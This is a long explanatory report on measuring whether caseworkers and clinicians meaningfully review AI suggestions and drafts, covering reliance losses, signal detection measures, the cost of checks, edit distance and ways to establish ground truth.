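Sometimes the agency has information that the caseworker lacks. If the income limit changes and nobody updates the tool, the people who maintain it may know that its suggestions are out of date. A caseworker who hasn't heard about the change can reasonably keep accepting them, though the agency has no good reason to keep displaying them. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which physicians seem to have had difficulty noticing malfunctions, and making them assess cases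 independently didn't help. The paper suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice malfunctions because they can monitor the system at scale. So it makes sense to judge the caseworker by what they could have found in the file, and the agency by what it could have found across all its files.

### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, gives a way to calculate the results of strategy grading. The researchers wanted to resolve a contradiction in published results. People with a tool often do better than they would alone but worse than the tool alone, which suggests they should follow it more. But outcome grading can show that most of their mistakes came from accepting wrong suggestions, which suggests they should follow it less.

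The framework's reliance level is in effect the switch rate, so it covers only cases where the person's own answer differs from the suggestion.

Two reference scores show how well the person could have done. The rational baseline is the score from always following the tool or never following it, whichever is better. The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each is right in such cases, and picks the one more likely to be right. The appropriate level of reliance is that of the ideal decision-maker. A person who relies on the tool more than this overrelies, and one who relies on it less underrelies.

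Suppose a caseworker and a tool disagree on 100 claims, 50 standard and 50 with a recent rent change. The tool is right on 45 of the standard claims and 15 of the rent-change claims, and the caseworker is right on the rest. The caseworker follows the tool on 40 of the standard claims and 30 of the rent-change claims, choosing at random within each group. The table shows how many claims different decision-makers would get right on average.

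| Decision-maker | Follows on standard claims | Follows on claims with a new rent | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the tool | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Always follows it (rational baseline) | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker (rational benchmark) | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow it 70 times | 50 | 20 | 72 |
| The caseworker | 40 | 30 | 60 |

The ideal decision-maker gets 20 more claims right than the baseline, and the caseworker gets none of this gain. The caseworker's reliance level is 70%, compared with an appropriate level of 50%. To separate the cost of following too often from the cost of following in the wrong cases, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score possible at the caseworker's own reliance level, which is 72. They then express both losses as shares of the available gain:

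reliance loss = (80 − 72) / 20 = 0.4

discrimination loss = (72 − 60) / 20 = 0.6

Following too often therefore accounts for 40% of the lost gain, and poor discrimination accounts for 60%.

The two losses can't always be fixed separately. Suppose a manager told the caseworker to follow the tool only 50 times, and the caseworker cut back in the same proportion on both kinds of claim. Their reliance level would be appropriate, but they would get only about 54 claims right instead of 60. The 50% level is best for someone who knows which 50 suggestions to follow.

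Guo and colleagues applied their framework to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered four-option LSAT questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. In the original analysis, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. Explanations seemed to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much.

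The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Their main problem was poor discrimination between suggestions to accept and suggestions to reject, and they achieved only a small part of the gain available over the baseline. Following too often can have little effect on performance because the extra suggestions people accept may come from questions where they and the AI are about equally likely to be right, or where both are wrong. Telling participants to trust the AI less would probably have achieved little, because they needed help working out which of its answers to accept.

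The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than its existence. The main calculation treats the experimental data as the whole truth about each question, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the right answers. This makes real people look worse at discriminating than they were. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the analysis with similar cases grouped, and reached the same conclusions.

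In another reanalysed experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even if participants had used their own judgments perfectly, they would have done little better than by copying the AI. An agency could calculate the gap between benchmark and baseline before paying to train its reviewers to discriminate better.

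The benchmark may also be too low if people know things that nobody recorded. For example, a caseworker who has phoned the landlord may have a good reason to override a suggestion that looks sound in the data. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) discusses this problem in a later version of the approach. The agency also needs first answers, ground truth and details of each case to do the calculation, which is more than most offices record.

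### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory uses only the catch rate and the false-alarm rate to separate discrimination from the overall tendency to accept or override. It has long been a standard method in psychology for studying how well people tell two kinds of things apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the formulas. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI systems and must detect wrong or unfair outputs.

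Signal detection theory assumes that each suggestion looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong suggestions look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look suspicious too. The reviewer overrides every suggestion more suspicious than some threshold. Sensitivity, usually written d′, is the distance between the average suspiciousness of wrong and correct suggestions, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold above the midpoint between those averages. It is positive when the reviewer leans towards accepting suggestions and negative when they lean towards overriding them.

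sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half the area under the curve lies below its mean of 0. Spreadsheets have a built-in function for this.

Reviewer A's catch rate of 0.80 gives a z of 0.842, and A's false-alarm rate of 10/950 gives −2.307. So:

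sensitivity = 0.842 − (−2.307) = 3.149, or about 3.1

response bias = −½ × (0.842 − 2.307) = 0.73

Reviewer C, who overrides at random, has a rate of 5% for both. The two z values are equal, so C's sensitivity is 0. C's response bias is 1.64, because C accepts almost everything.

The formulas give no answer for Reviewer B, who overrode nothing, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction adds half a case to each count of overrides and one case to each total. For B this gives override rates of 0.5/51 and 0.5/951, and a sensitivity of about 0.9, although B never looks at a file. The correction creates this sensitivity because B saw far more correct suggestions than wrong ones. An agency should report only that such a reviewer overrode nothing.

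The best response bias depends on the situation. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how to calculate the best threshold from the reviewer's sensitivity, how common the errors are and how costly each kind of mistake is. In terms of response bias:

best response bias = ln[(correct suggestions / wrong suggestions) × (cost of a mistaken override / cost of a missed error)] / sensitivity

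If both mistakes are equally bad, A's best response bias is ln(950/50) / 3.149, or about 0.94. A's actual bias is 0.73, so A overrides slightly too readily, but correcting this would prevent only about one wrong decision in 1,000 claims. If a missed error is five times as bad as a mistaken override, the best bias falls to 0.42. A would then override about 22 correct suggestions instead of 10, and miss about six wrong ones instead of 10.

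The formulas give a sensitivity of about 0.3 for people in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues who saw only the suggestion, and about 0.4 for those who also saw explanations and separate assessments. The response bias differed more, at about 0.3 for the first group and about 0.6 for the second.

Separating sensitivity from response bias also helps with choosing a remedy. *Beyond AI advice* compares its ten datasets on both. Accepting more suggestions would have been enough to help the people judging fake hotel reviews, but not those classifying book reviews. Working alone, people classified 88% of the book reviews correctly and the AI 84%, and people's response bias was already close to neutral. Only a large improvement in sensitivity would have let them match the procedure in which a second person settles disagreements.

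Values from different studies are not always comparable. *Beyond AI advice* counts accepting a correct suggestion as a hit, so a positive response bias means a tendency to reject advice. It also leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The averages it reports for disagreements imply a sensitivity of about 0.4, which can't be fairly compared with A's 3.1 because A's value covers all 1,000 suggestions.

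Researchers can also apply signal detection theory to people's decisions, without asking whether each suggestion was right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the UK whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had different kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but all three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence to answer that the theme was present. People who got tools for exploring the evidence, without a recommendation, kept roughly the same threshold as those working alone. But they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

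A benefits office could have the same problem. If suggestions made caseworkers more willing to refuse claims, the office might make more wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful grants, with no change in overall accuracy. People who knew more about the word task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different, so experience may not protect caseworkers from such a shift. However, the participants were laypeople, and each made only 20 judgments.

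The calculations for A assume that suspiciousness follows a normal curve with the same spread for correct and wrong suggestions, and that A applies the same threshold all day. These assumptions can easily fail. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong suggestions openly contradict the file, and the other 10 depend on a missing document. A would catch the 40 and miss the 10. Lowering the threshold would only produce more mistaken overrides, so the estimate that A could cut the misses to six would be wrong.

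The estimates also need many cases. With 50 wrong suggestions, the 95% confidence interval for A's sensitivity runs from about 2.7 to 3.6. That is precise enough to tell A from C, but not to rank A against a similar colleague. A low sensitivity also doesn't show whether a reviewer failed to look or there was nothing in the file to find.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Reviewer A's sensitivity comes from reading files, which takes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes an experiment in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error costs 600 minutes of later work. If a share q of suggestions is wrong and a check catches every error, checking saves an average of 600q minutes per case. It therefore pays when:

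600q > 27, or q > 27/600 = 4.5%

Lijo put these figures in the instructions for an AI reviewer, which checked financial figures in another AI's drafts. They don't come from office work, but an agency can do the same calculation with its own costs.

By Lijo's figures, reviewer B, who accepts every suggestion, loses less time per claim than reviewer A, who checks them. The tool is right 95% of the time, so if every wrong decision loses 600 minutes, B loses an average of 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes per claim. Checking takes 27 minutes, so even a perfect check would save only three minutes. A still gets 2% of claims wrong, which adds 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes and brings A's total to 39 minutes per claim, nine more than B's.

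This changes if the tool gets worse. At 80% accuracy, B's approach takes 120 minutes per claim and A's takes less than 60. But an office where everyone worked like B could not tell from its own reviews that accuracy had fallen.

In Lijo's experiment, how much the AI reviewer checked depended on the error rate it expected. When Lijo told it the true rate, it almost always checked either everything or nothing. It usually checked nothing at a 2% error rate and always checked everything at 10% or more. In another test, 30% of drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. It made no checks on 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the final documents contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Skipping the checks was sensible given what the reviewer had been told. The fault lay with the information, as it would if an agency gave caseworkers an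 accuracy figure from before the income limit changed.

Lijo also calculates how much time a reviewer loses by misjudging the error rate, in a model where finding an error takes five minutes on average. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are checks too little and loses about 34 minutes per task, while one who thinks they are ten times more common checks too much and loses only about seven. These figures apply when errors are common enough that even the overconfident reviewer does some checking. They suggest that a reviewer who is unsure how good a tool is should check more rather than less.

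Reviewers can usually do a partial check rather than a full one or none. In Lijo's experiment, looking up a single line took three minutes and caught about a third of the errors. At a 5% error rate, those three minutes saved almost 10, and the lookup would save more time than it took at any error rate above about 1.6%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) similarly assumes that people find obvious errors early and that deeper checks, such as redoing the calculation or consulting an expert, take more and more effort. A caseworker might confirm the income and rent on every claim, and read the whole file only when something looks odd.

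Quicker checks also lower the break-even error rate. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly when they make a suggestion easy to verify, as when an AI that claims a maze has an exit highlights the route. If a tool showed the caseworker the page with the claimant's income, and this reduced a full check from 27 minutes to five, checking would be worthwhile above an error rate of about 0.8%. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, warns that this is harder for work that depends on judgment, where checking can take nearly as much effort as deciding the case from scratch and a tool saves nothing if someone has to review every suggestion.

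### What a duty to review adds

The 600 minutes assigned to a missed error have to include everyone's losses. Lijo notes that the person harmed by a missed error is often not the person who missed it. If an agency counts only the staff time it spends on appeals, it leaves out the claimant who can't pay the rent in the meantime. Suppose including the claimant's losses raises the total to the equivalent of 6,000 minutes. The break-even error rate for a 27-minute check then falls from 4.5% to 0.45%.

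Even with the right costs, the calculation shows only whether checking is worthwhile on average. The law may require a review for other reasons. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* lists legitimacy, accountability, dignity and autonomy as reasons for human oversight, along with safety and better performance. A claimant may be entitled to have a person consider their case and answer for the decision, however accurate the tool is.

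European law points in this direction. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and its general data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* notes that the legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. If B signs every suggestion without opening the file, it is doubtful that B's signature makes the decision any less automated.

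The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), says oversight must be substantive, not just symbolic, and calls it effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. B fails this test because every claimant would get the same decision without B. But a purely outcome-based test has the weakness that Fok and Weld identified. If a tool made no mistakes for a year, even the most diligent reviewer would have nothing to correct.

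*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) focuses instead on the reviewer's position, proposing that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. B can override suggestions and open any file, but apparently doesn't intend to review anything. A reviewer with forty files due by Friday may have the right intentions but no time to use the information.

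If the law requires a person to examine every case, an agency can't use the 4.5% threshold to decide which claims to leave unread. It can still use the threshold to decide which claims deserve more than the minimum examination.

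## What do edits to a drafted text show about the review?

A letter telling a claimant the outcome of a housing claim may state the household's income, the income limit, the reason for the decision and the deadline for an appeal, as well as the decision itself. If a language model drafts the letter, the caseworker might correct the income, soften the opening and leave the rest. The caseworker has then accepted only part of the draft, so measures such as the agreement rate don't fit the letter as a whole. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can also accept a model's argument but not the recommendation it supports. A caseworker who keeps every reason in the draft but changes the decision has still partly relied on the draft.

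An office that uses drafts can usually keep both the draft and the letter it sent, so it can at least count the changes.

### Edit distance

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The best-known version, Levenshtein distance, counts edits to single characters. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) uses it to measure how far legal citations written by language models are from the correct ones.

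Turning "The claimant is eligible" into "The claimant is not eligible" takes four insertions, three letters and a space. Four edits are a lot in a short sentence and very little in a long report, so researchers often normalise the distance:

normalised edit distance = edit distance / length of the longer text

The final sentence has 28 characters, so its normalised distance is 4/28, or 14%. If the sentence is part of a 600-character letter and nothing else changes, the distance is only 4/600, or 0.7%, even though the edit reverses the decision.

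A caseworker can also rewrite much of a draft and miss an error in it. For example, a caseworker might change "Failure to provide the documents by 3 May will result in refusal" to "Please send us the documents by 3 May so that we can pay you". Counted in words instead of characters, this change takes nine edits, or 64% of the 14-word final sentence. The new version is much kinder, but if the deadline is really 31 May, it still gives the claimant the wrong date, which one more character would have corrected.

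The measured amount of editing also depends on the denominator. Some tools divide the number of edited words by the length of the final text instead of the length of the draft or final text, whichever is longer. If a caseworker cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words, the 200 deletions then count as 200% of the text instead of 67%.

### A measure of correction effort

Translation companies often pay translators to correct machine translations, a practice called post-editing. In 2006, Matthew Snover and colleagues proposed the translation edit rate, which is the number of edits needed to turn a machine's output into an acceptable translation, divided by the length of a reference translation. In one version, a person makes only the changes needed for the text to read fluently and have the right meaning. A low rate indicates a good translation because the person had little to correct.

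That reasoning assumes that the editor fixes everything wrong with the draft, so that the edits measure the draft's quality. An agency looking for rubber-stamping wants to use edit distance to measure the editor instead, often without knowing how good the draft was. A low edit distance, even zero, could mean that a caseworker spent an hour confirming every claim in a good draft or that they didn't read a bad one.

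Research on medical messages has adopted edit distance as a measure. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of language models that draft replies to patients, and reports that researchers commonly used it along with message length. Both are reasonable measures of whether drafts save clinicians work, but they don't show whether clinicians caught the mistakes in them.

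### Errors that survive editing

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors, either factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

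epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Since they missed the errors in about 67% of these drafts, they must have edited roughly 22% to 32% but left the error in place. A manager who looked only for unedited drafts would have overlooked between a third and a half of the missed errors.

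Editors seem to find obvious gaps more easily than subtle mistakes. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers. Most who worked from one type of draft restored an instruction that was conspicuously missing from the description of a cooking video. But only two of 15 revised a subtly wrong description of a neuron that a professional had flagged. Another participant added a missing action to a scene from the film *Tangled*, but still called Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did.

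Checking a draft can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Garbled words are presumably easier to notice than a fluent sentence with the wrong dose. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. For example, a refusal letter can read well even if it doesn't mention the right to appeal.

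### Comparing edited texts with unaided ones

Edits show how much the final text differs from the draft, but not how much the draft influenced the writer. To measure that influence, researchers need to know what people would have written without the draft, just as studies of decisions need an answer given before the suggestion is shown, or one given without it.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had six radiation oncologists answer questions from fictional cancer patients. They first wrote their own replies and later edited GPT-4 drafts until the drafts were fit to send. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The researchers also sorted the content into ten categories, such as education and instructions to come in for an examination. The edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts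 in these categories, but they differed strongly from the replies the physicians wrote alone.

Some of the extra content was useful, such as education and advice on what to do if things got worse. But the drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise. Chen, Guevara and colleagues therefore suggest that physicians may adopt the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. The physicians' replies also became more alike, with the average kappa for agreement on content rising from 0.10 to 0.52. In a benefits office, this would make letters more consistent but also spread any mistake the drafts shared.

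In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Different surgeons answered each question in three ways: writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, and telling the model how to revise its draft. When they could edit directly, the surgeons changed 34 of the 144 drafts and sent the other 110 (76%) as they were. One surgeon would normally have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in a draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

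The surgeons' answers were better with a draft than without one, even though this use of the drafts looks like overreliance. Other surgeons, who didn't know how their colleagues had produced each answer, rated the edited ones as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. Answers written from scratch were shorter, averaging 90 characters compared with 335, and surgeons said they worried about forgetting things. Surgeons may also have read the drafts they left unchanged. The published times imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each, which is enough to read 60 words.

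Edit distance was a poor guide to quality here. It did not differ significantly between direct editing and instructing the model, although the raters judged the instructed answers less harmful. When Sharma and colleagues sorted the changes in edited answers, they counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and nine changes of wording or structure. Corrections were only about a fifth of the changes, and much of the editing reflected the surgeons' preference for short answers. In one correction, however, a surgeon reversed the meaning of a draft by replacing a statement to patients that no needle goes into the eye with one that some steps use needles.

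### Edits in everyday work

Hospitals that use drafts every day have produced larger datasets, though these rarely show whether the final text was right. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 physicians in California who used a tool that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. In the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unedited. Physicians also rated 356 drafts and found that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The published figures don't link those errors to the edits, so readers can't tell how many remained in the final notes.

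The average share of words that individual physicians changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some may have been more careful than others, but their work also differed. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% among ear, nose and throat specialists. Personal habits may matter too. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of academics editing abstracts, found that more confident authors tended to make smaller edits, although the result was not quite statistically significant. Their trust in AI made little difference. A team leader comparing caseworkers' edits should at least compare people who handle the same kinds of claim.

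Clinicians often don't use the draft at all. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analysed 919 replies by clinicians at a Dutch hospital, who could start from an AI draft or a blank page. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases but often deleted nearly all of it, and only a quarter of all replies kept a substantial amount of its text. Those replies had a median word-overlap score of 0.86, where 1 means that all the words match. The median was 0.16 for replies started from a blank page, which indicates roughly how much two texts overlap just because they answer the same question.

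The Dutch study's measure of "words adjusted" can miss edits because it is only the difference in length between the draft and the reply, divided by the length of the draft. A clinician who replaced every word with another would score 0%. Clinicians who started from a blank page scored 46%, less than the 51% for those who opened the draft and discarded almost all of it.

The share of drafts used or sent unedited also depends on which drafts are counted. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of AI drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. An agency could divide its unedited letters by all drafts, all letters sent, or all letters that began as drafts, and get very different results.

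The drafts people choose to use are not typical either. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts at Stanford. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Clinicians seem to have weeded out drafts with obvious problems, such as another patient's data. Some subtler errors, such as failing to refer an urgent case, were relatively more common in the drafts they used. This is weak evidence, because the used drafts contained only 36 errors in total and the checker's labels exactly matched a physician's in only half of a test sample.

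### Evidence from outside medicine

Research on edited drafts in offices is much thinner, and its results vary too widely to give an agency a normal amount of editing to use as a standard. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a professional who reworked an AI-drafted vendor questionnaire. The median answer kept only 1.2% of the draft's text, and none kept more than half. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) collected 36 texts from freelance writers and found an average similarity of 0.84 between the AI's draft and the final version. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people had to edit AI-written paragraphs until the text reflected their own opinions. They made so few changes that, in one analysis, the researchers replaced edit distance with a record of whether the person had edited the text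 at all.

The completed questionnaire shared 26% of its ten-word sequences with the blank form because both contained the same questions and instructions. Decision letters have similar fixed paragraphs about appeals and data protection. Unless an office removes these paragraphs before comparing texts, a caseworker who rewrites everything specific to the claimant may seem to have kept most of the draft.

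The share of a draft that survives editing is a different measure from the share of the final text that came from the draft. In the questionnaire, 7.9% of the AI's answer text survived, and that text made up 20.5% of the professional's answer text.

The freelance writers' high similarity score leaves out some of their work. They exchanged up to 18 messages with the chatbot, asking for revisions or combining several versions, before editing the result. If a caseworker tells a model to change "refuse" to "grant" and sends the new draft unchanged, comparing only that draft with the letter sent gives an edit distance of zero. To detect the caseworker's change, the office also needs to keep the first draft and the instructions.

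### Comparing meanings

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how similar the sentences and paragraphs are in meaning, in addition to edit distance. This requires only the two texts and a language model. It avoids counting a harmless paraphrase as a major change, so the friendlier request for documents would score as fairly close to the original. But a model can also rate "The claimant is eligible" and "The claimant is not eligible" as close, because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

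The result depends heavily on how broadly the program defines a match. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. A trained model searched the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. Unmatched sentences in the reply counted as expected additions, and unmatched text in the draft as expected deletions. The overall score combined the share of the draft that had a match with the share of the reply that the draft covered. For three small models without special training or guidance, this score averaged 0.10 out of 1 on one set of messages. The same drafts scored 0.58 when only shared themes counted, such as reassurance or plans for tests.

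These scores estimate how much of a draft a clinician would have to change to arrive at their own reply, which can differ greatly from how much they actually change, as the oncologists' replies show. A large gap suggests that the draft is shaping what people write. It doesn't prove overreliance, because a draft can differ from what the reviewer would have written and still be better. An agency would also need experienced caseworkers to write some letters without a draft.

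### Counting claims

To find out whether reviewers correct mistakes, an office can divide each letter into separate claims and check what happened to each one. Suppose a caseworker reviews a draft refusal and makes one change:

| Claim | Kind | Draft | Final letter | Correct version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household size | Fact | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Monthly income | Fact | £1,900 | £1,900 | £1,600 |
| Appeal deadline | Fact | 3 May | 31 May | 31 May |
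| Monthly income limit | Reason | £1,750 | £1,750 | £1,750 |
| Income compared with the limit | Reason | Over | Over | Under |
| Decision | Outcome | Refuse | Refuse | Grant |

Four of the draft's six claims were wrong, and the caseworker corrected one, so the catch rate for claims is 25%. They changed neither of the two correct claims, so the false-alarm rate is 0%. They changed one of the three facts but left both reasons and the outcome unchanged. The edit distance is one character.

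The 25% figure is a little harsh, because three of the four wrong claims come from one mistake about income. If we count original mistakes instead, the caseworker caught one of two. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) found the same problem in real AI-drafted legal letters, where factual errors in traffic cases undermined the legal reasoning built on them. An office should therefore record which claims depend on which, so that it doesn't count one mistake, such as a misread payslip, several times.

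A list of claims taken from the draft also can't include anything the draft left out. To catch omissions, the office needs a separate list of what each letter must contain. To calculate catch rates, it needs the correct version of every claim, and establishing those takes far more work than comparing two texts.

Without correct versions, an office can still count edits by kind. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for 200 AI-drafted clinical notes in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* They identified 713 passages that clinicians had edited, each of which could belong to several categories. Tests and procedures featured in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only 3% involved courtesy or empathy, and 4% changed how certain a statement was, for example from "due to" to "likely due to". A similar one-word edit to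 a decision letter could turn an accusation into a suspicion.

Sorting edits takes judgment, and the eight coders in this study reached an average kappa of only 0.57 after training, so small differences between teams might reflect who did the coding. The categories show what clinicians changed, but not why or whether they were right to. If the office also records the suggested and final decisions as separate fields, it can count changes to the outcome more easily, using ordinary agreement and override rates for that part of the letter.

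### Letters sent unedited

The share of drafts sent unedited is the easiest of these measures to collect, since it requires no coding or correct answers. Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring it over time, together with the share that are heavily edited, to detect changes in how carefully physicians review notes. But the unedited share could also rise because the drafts have improved, and caseworkers who know that managers are watching it can lower it by making a trivial edit to every letter, such as changing a comma.

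The share of drafts left unedited is more informative when an agency knows how many drafts contain errors. If the unedited share is higher than the share of error-free drafts, some errors got through, just as some must when an agreement rate is higher than the tool's accuracy. In the California pilot, physicians found no problem in 68% of the drafts they rated and left only 15% of notes unedited, so this comparison doesn't show that any errors were missed. It also can't detect errors that physicians missed in notes they edited for other reasons.

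## How can an agency find out which suggestions were wrong?

Catch rates, false-alarm rates and the ratios built on first answers all need ground truth, which everyday casework rarely supplies. A benefits office knows what the tool suggested and what the caseworker decided, but usually not which decision was right, because such a tool is mostly useful where there is no quick way to find that out.

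An accurate tool makes it harder to measure how often a caseworker catches wrong suggestions. If the tool is right 99% of the time, a caseworker who decides 400 claims a year sees about four wrong suggestions a year. Even if the agency could identify all four, and the caseworker had caught three, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 30% to 95%. Collecting 50 wrong suggestions for one caseworker would take more than 12 years.

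To find out which suggestions were wrong, an agency has to check those that caseworkers accepted as well as the few they overrode. Checking only the overrides would show which of them were mistakes, but it would miss every wrong suggestion that a caseworker accepted. To find these, an agency can have other officers decide a sample of claims again, wait for appeals and later outcomes, or plant errors of its own.

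### Deciding a sample of claims again

In a blind re-decision, the agency picks claims at random, and an experienced officer decides each one again from the file without seeing the suggestion or the first decision. If the agency instead withholds suggestions at random, each claim gets only one decision, with nothing to check it against.

An experiment on teaching videos shows why the officer should be blind to the suggestion. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated every video alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and could revise their own ratings. Their agreement with one another rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of reference answers also affected how accurate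 the AI looked. Its scores differed by an average of 0.85 points from the consensus of the blind ratings, but by 0.55 from answers set by one researcher who had read the AI's comments.

Blind experts can agree and still be wrong, so the researcher may sometimes have been right to side with the AI. In one biology video, the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

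More often they disagree, and when wrong suggestions are rare, even a little disagreement can badly distort the results. Suppose officers re-decide 500 claims, the tool was right on 495, and the officers are right 95% of the time. They will disagree with nearly all of the five wrong suggestions, but also with about 25 correct ones. If the agency treats the officers' answers as ground truth, it will count about 30 suggestions as wrong. Assuming a caseworker's mistakes are unrelated to the officers', one who overrides 80% of wrong suggestions and 1% of correct ones will appear to have a catch rate of about 14%.

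A second officer can remove most of these false errors by deciding the 30 disputed claims, mixed with some undisputed ones so the officer can't tell which are disputed. If the two officers' mistakes are independent, both will disagree with the suggestion on only about six claims, and four or five of those suggestions will be wrong. This works less well if the officers share a misunderstanding of the rules.

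Housing rules are more definite than standards for good teaching, so officers should agree more often than the video raters did. But they will still disagree on some questions, such as whether two people live together as a couple. An agency can measure how often officers disagree by having two of them re-decide some of the same claims. If careful officers still disagree after discussing the file, leaving the claim out of the catch rate is fairer than treating one officer's decision as correct.

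Blind re-decision is better for checking the tool than for checking individual caseworkers. If an agency re-decided 500 claims and found five wrong suggestions, it could estimate the tool's accuracy at between about 97.7% and 99.6%. But at that rate it would have to re-decide about 5,000 claims to find 50 wrong suggestions, and those would be spread across all its caseworkers.

### Appeals and later outcomes

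Appeals cost the agency nothing extra to collect, and a tribunal has usually looked at the evidence carefully. But the errors found on appeal are very unrepresentative of errors overall.

An agency that finds wrong suggestions only through successful appeals can overestimate how often caseworkers follow them. Suppose a tool wrongly suggests refusing 100 eligible claimants. Caseworkers catch 60 of the errors and grant those claims. Of the 40 people they refuse, four appeal and win. In all four cases the caseworker followed the wrong suggestion, so agreement-when-wrong among these appeals is 100%, although the true figure is 40%. The 60 claimants whose caseworkers caught the error have nothing to appeal. People who wrongly receive money rarely complain, so appeals also miss nearly all wrongful grants.

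Appeal rates also depend on how much help claimants get. If another office wrongly refuses 40 claimants too, but a local advice centre helps a quarter of them to appeal, that office will lose ten appeals instead of four. A manager comparing the two offices might wrongly conclude that the second has worse caseworkers.

As in the bail trial, some outcomes remain unknown. A lender doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A wrongly refused housing claimant may move in with relatives and never contact the office again.

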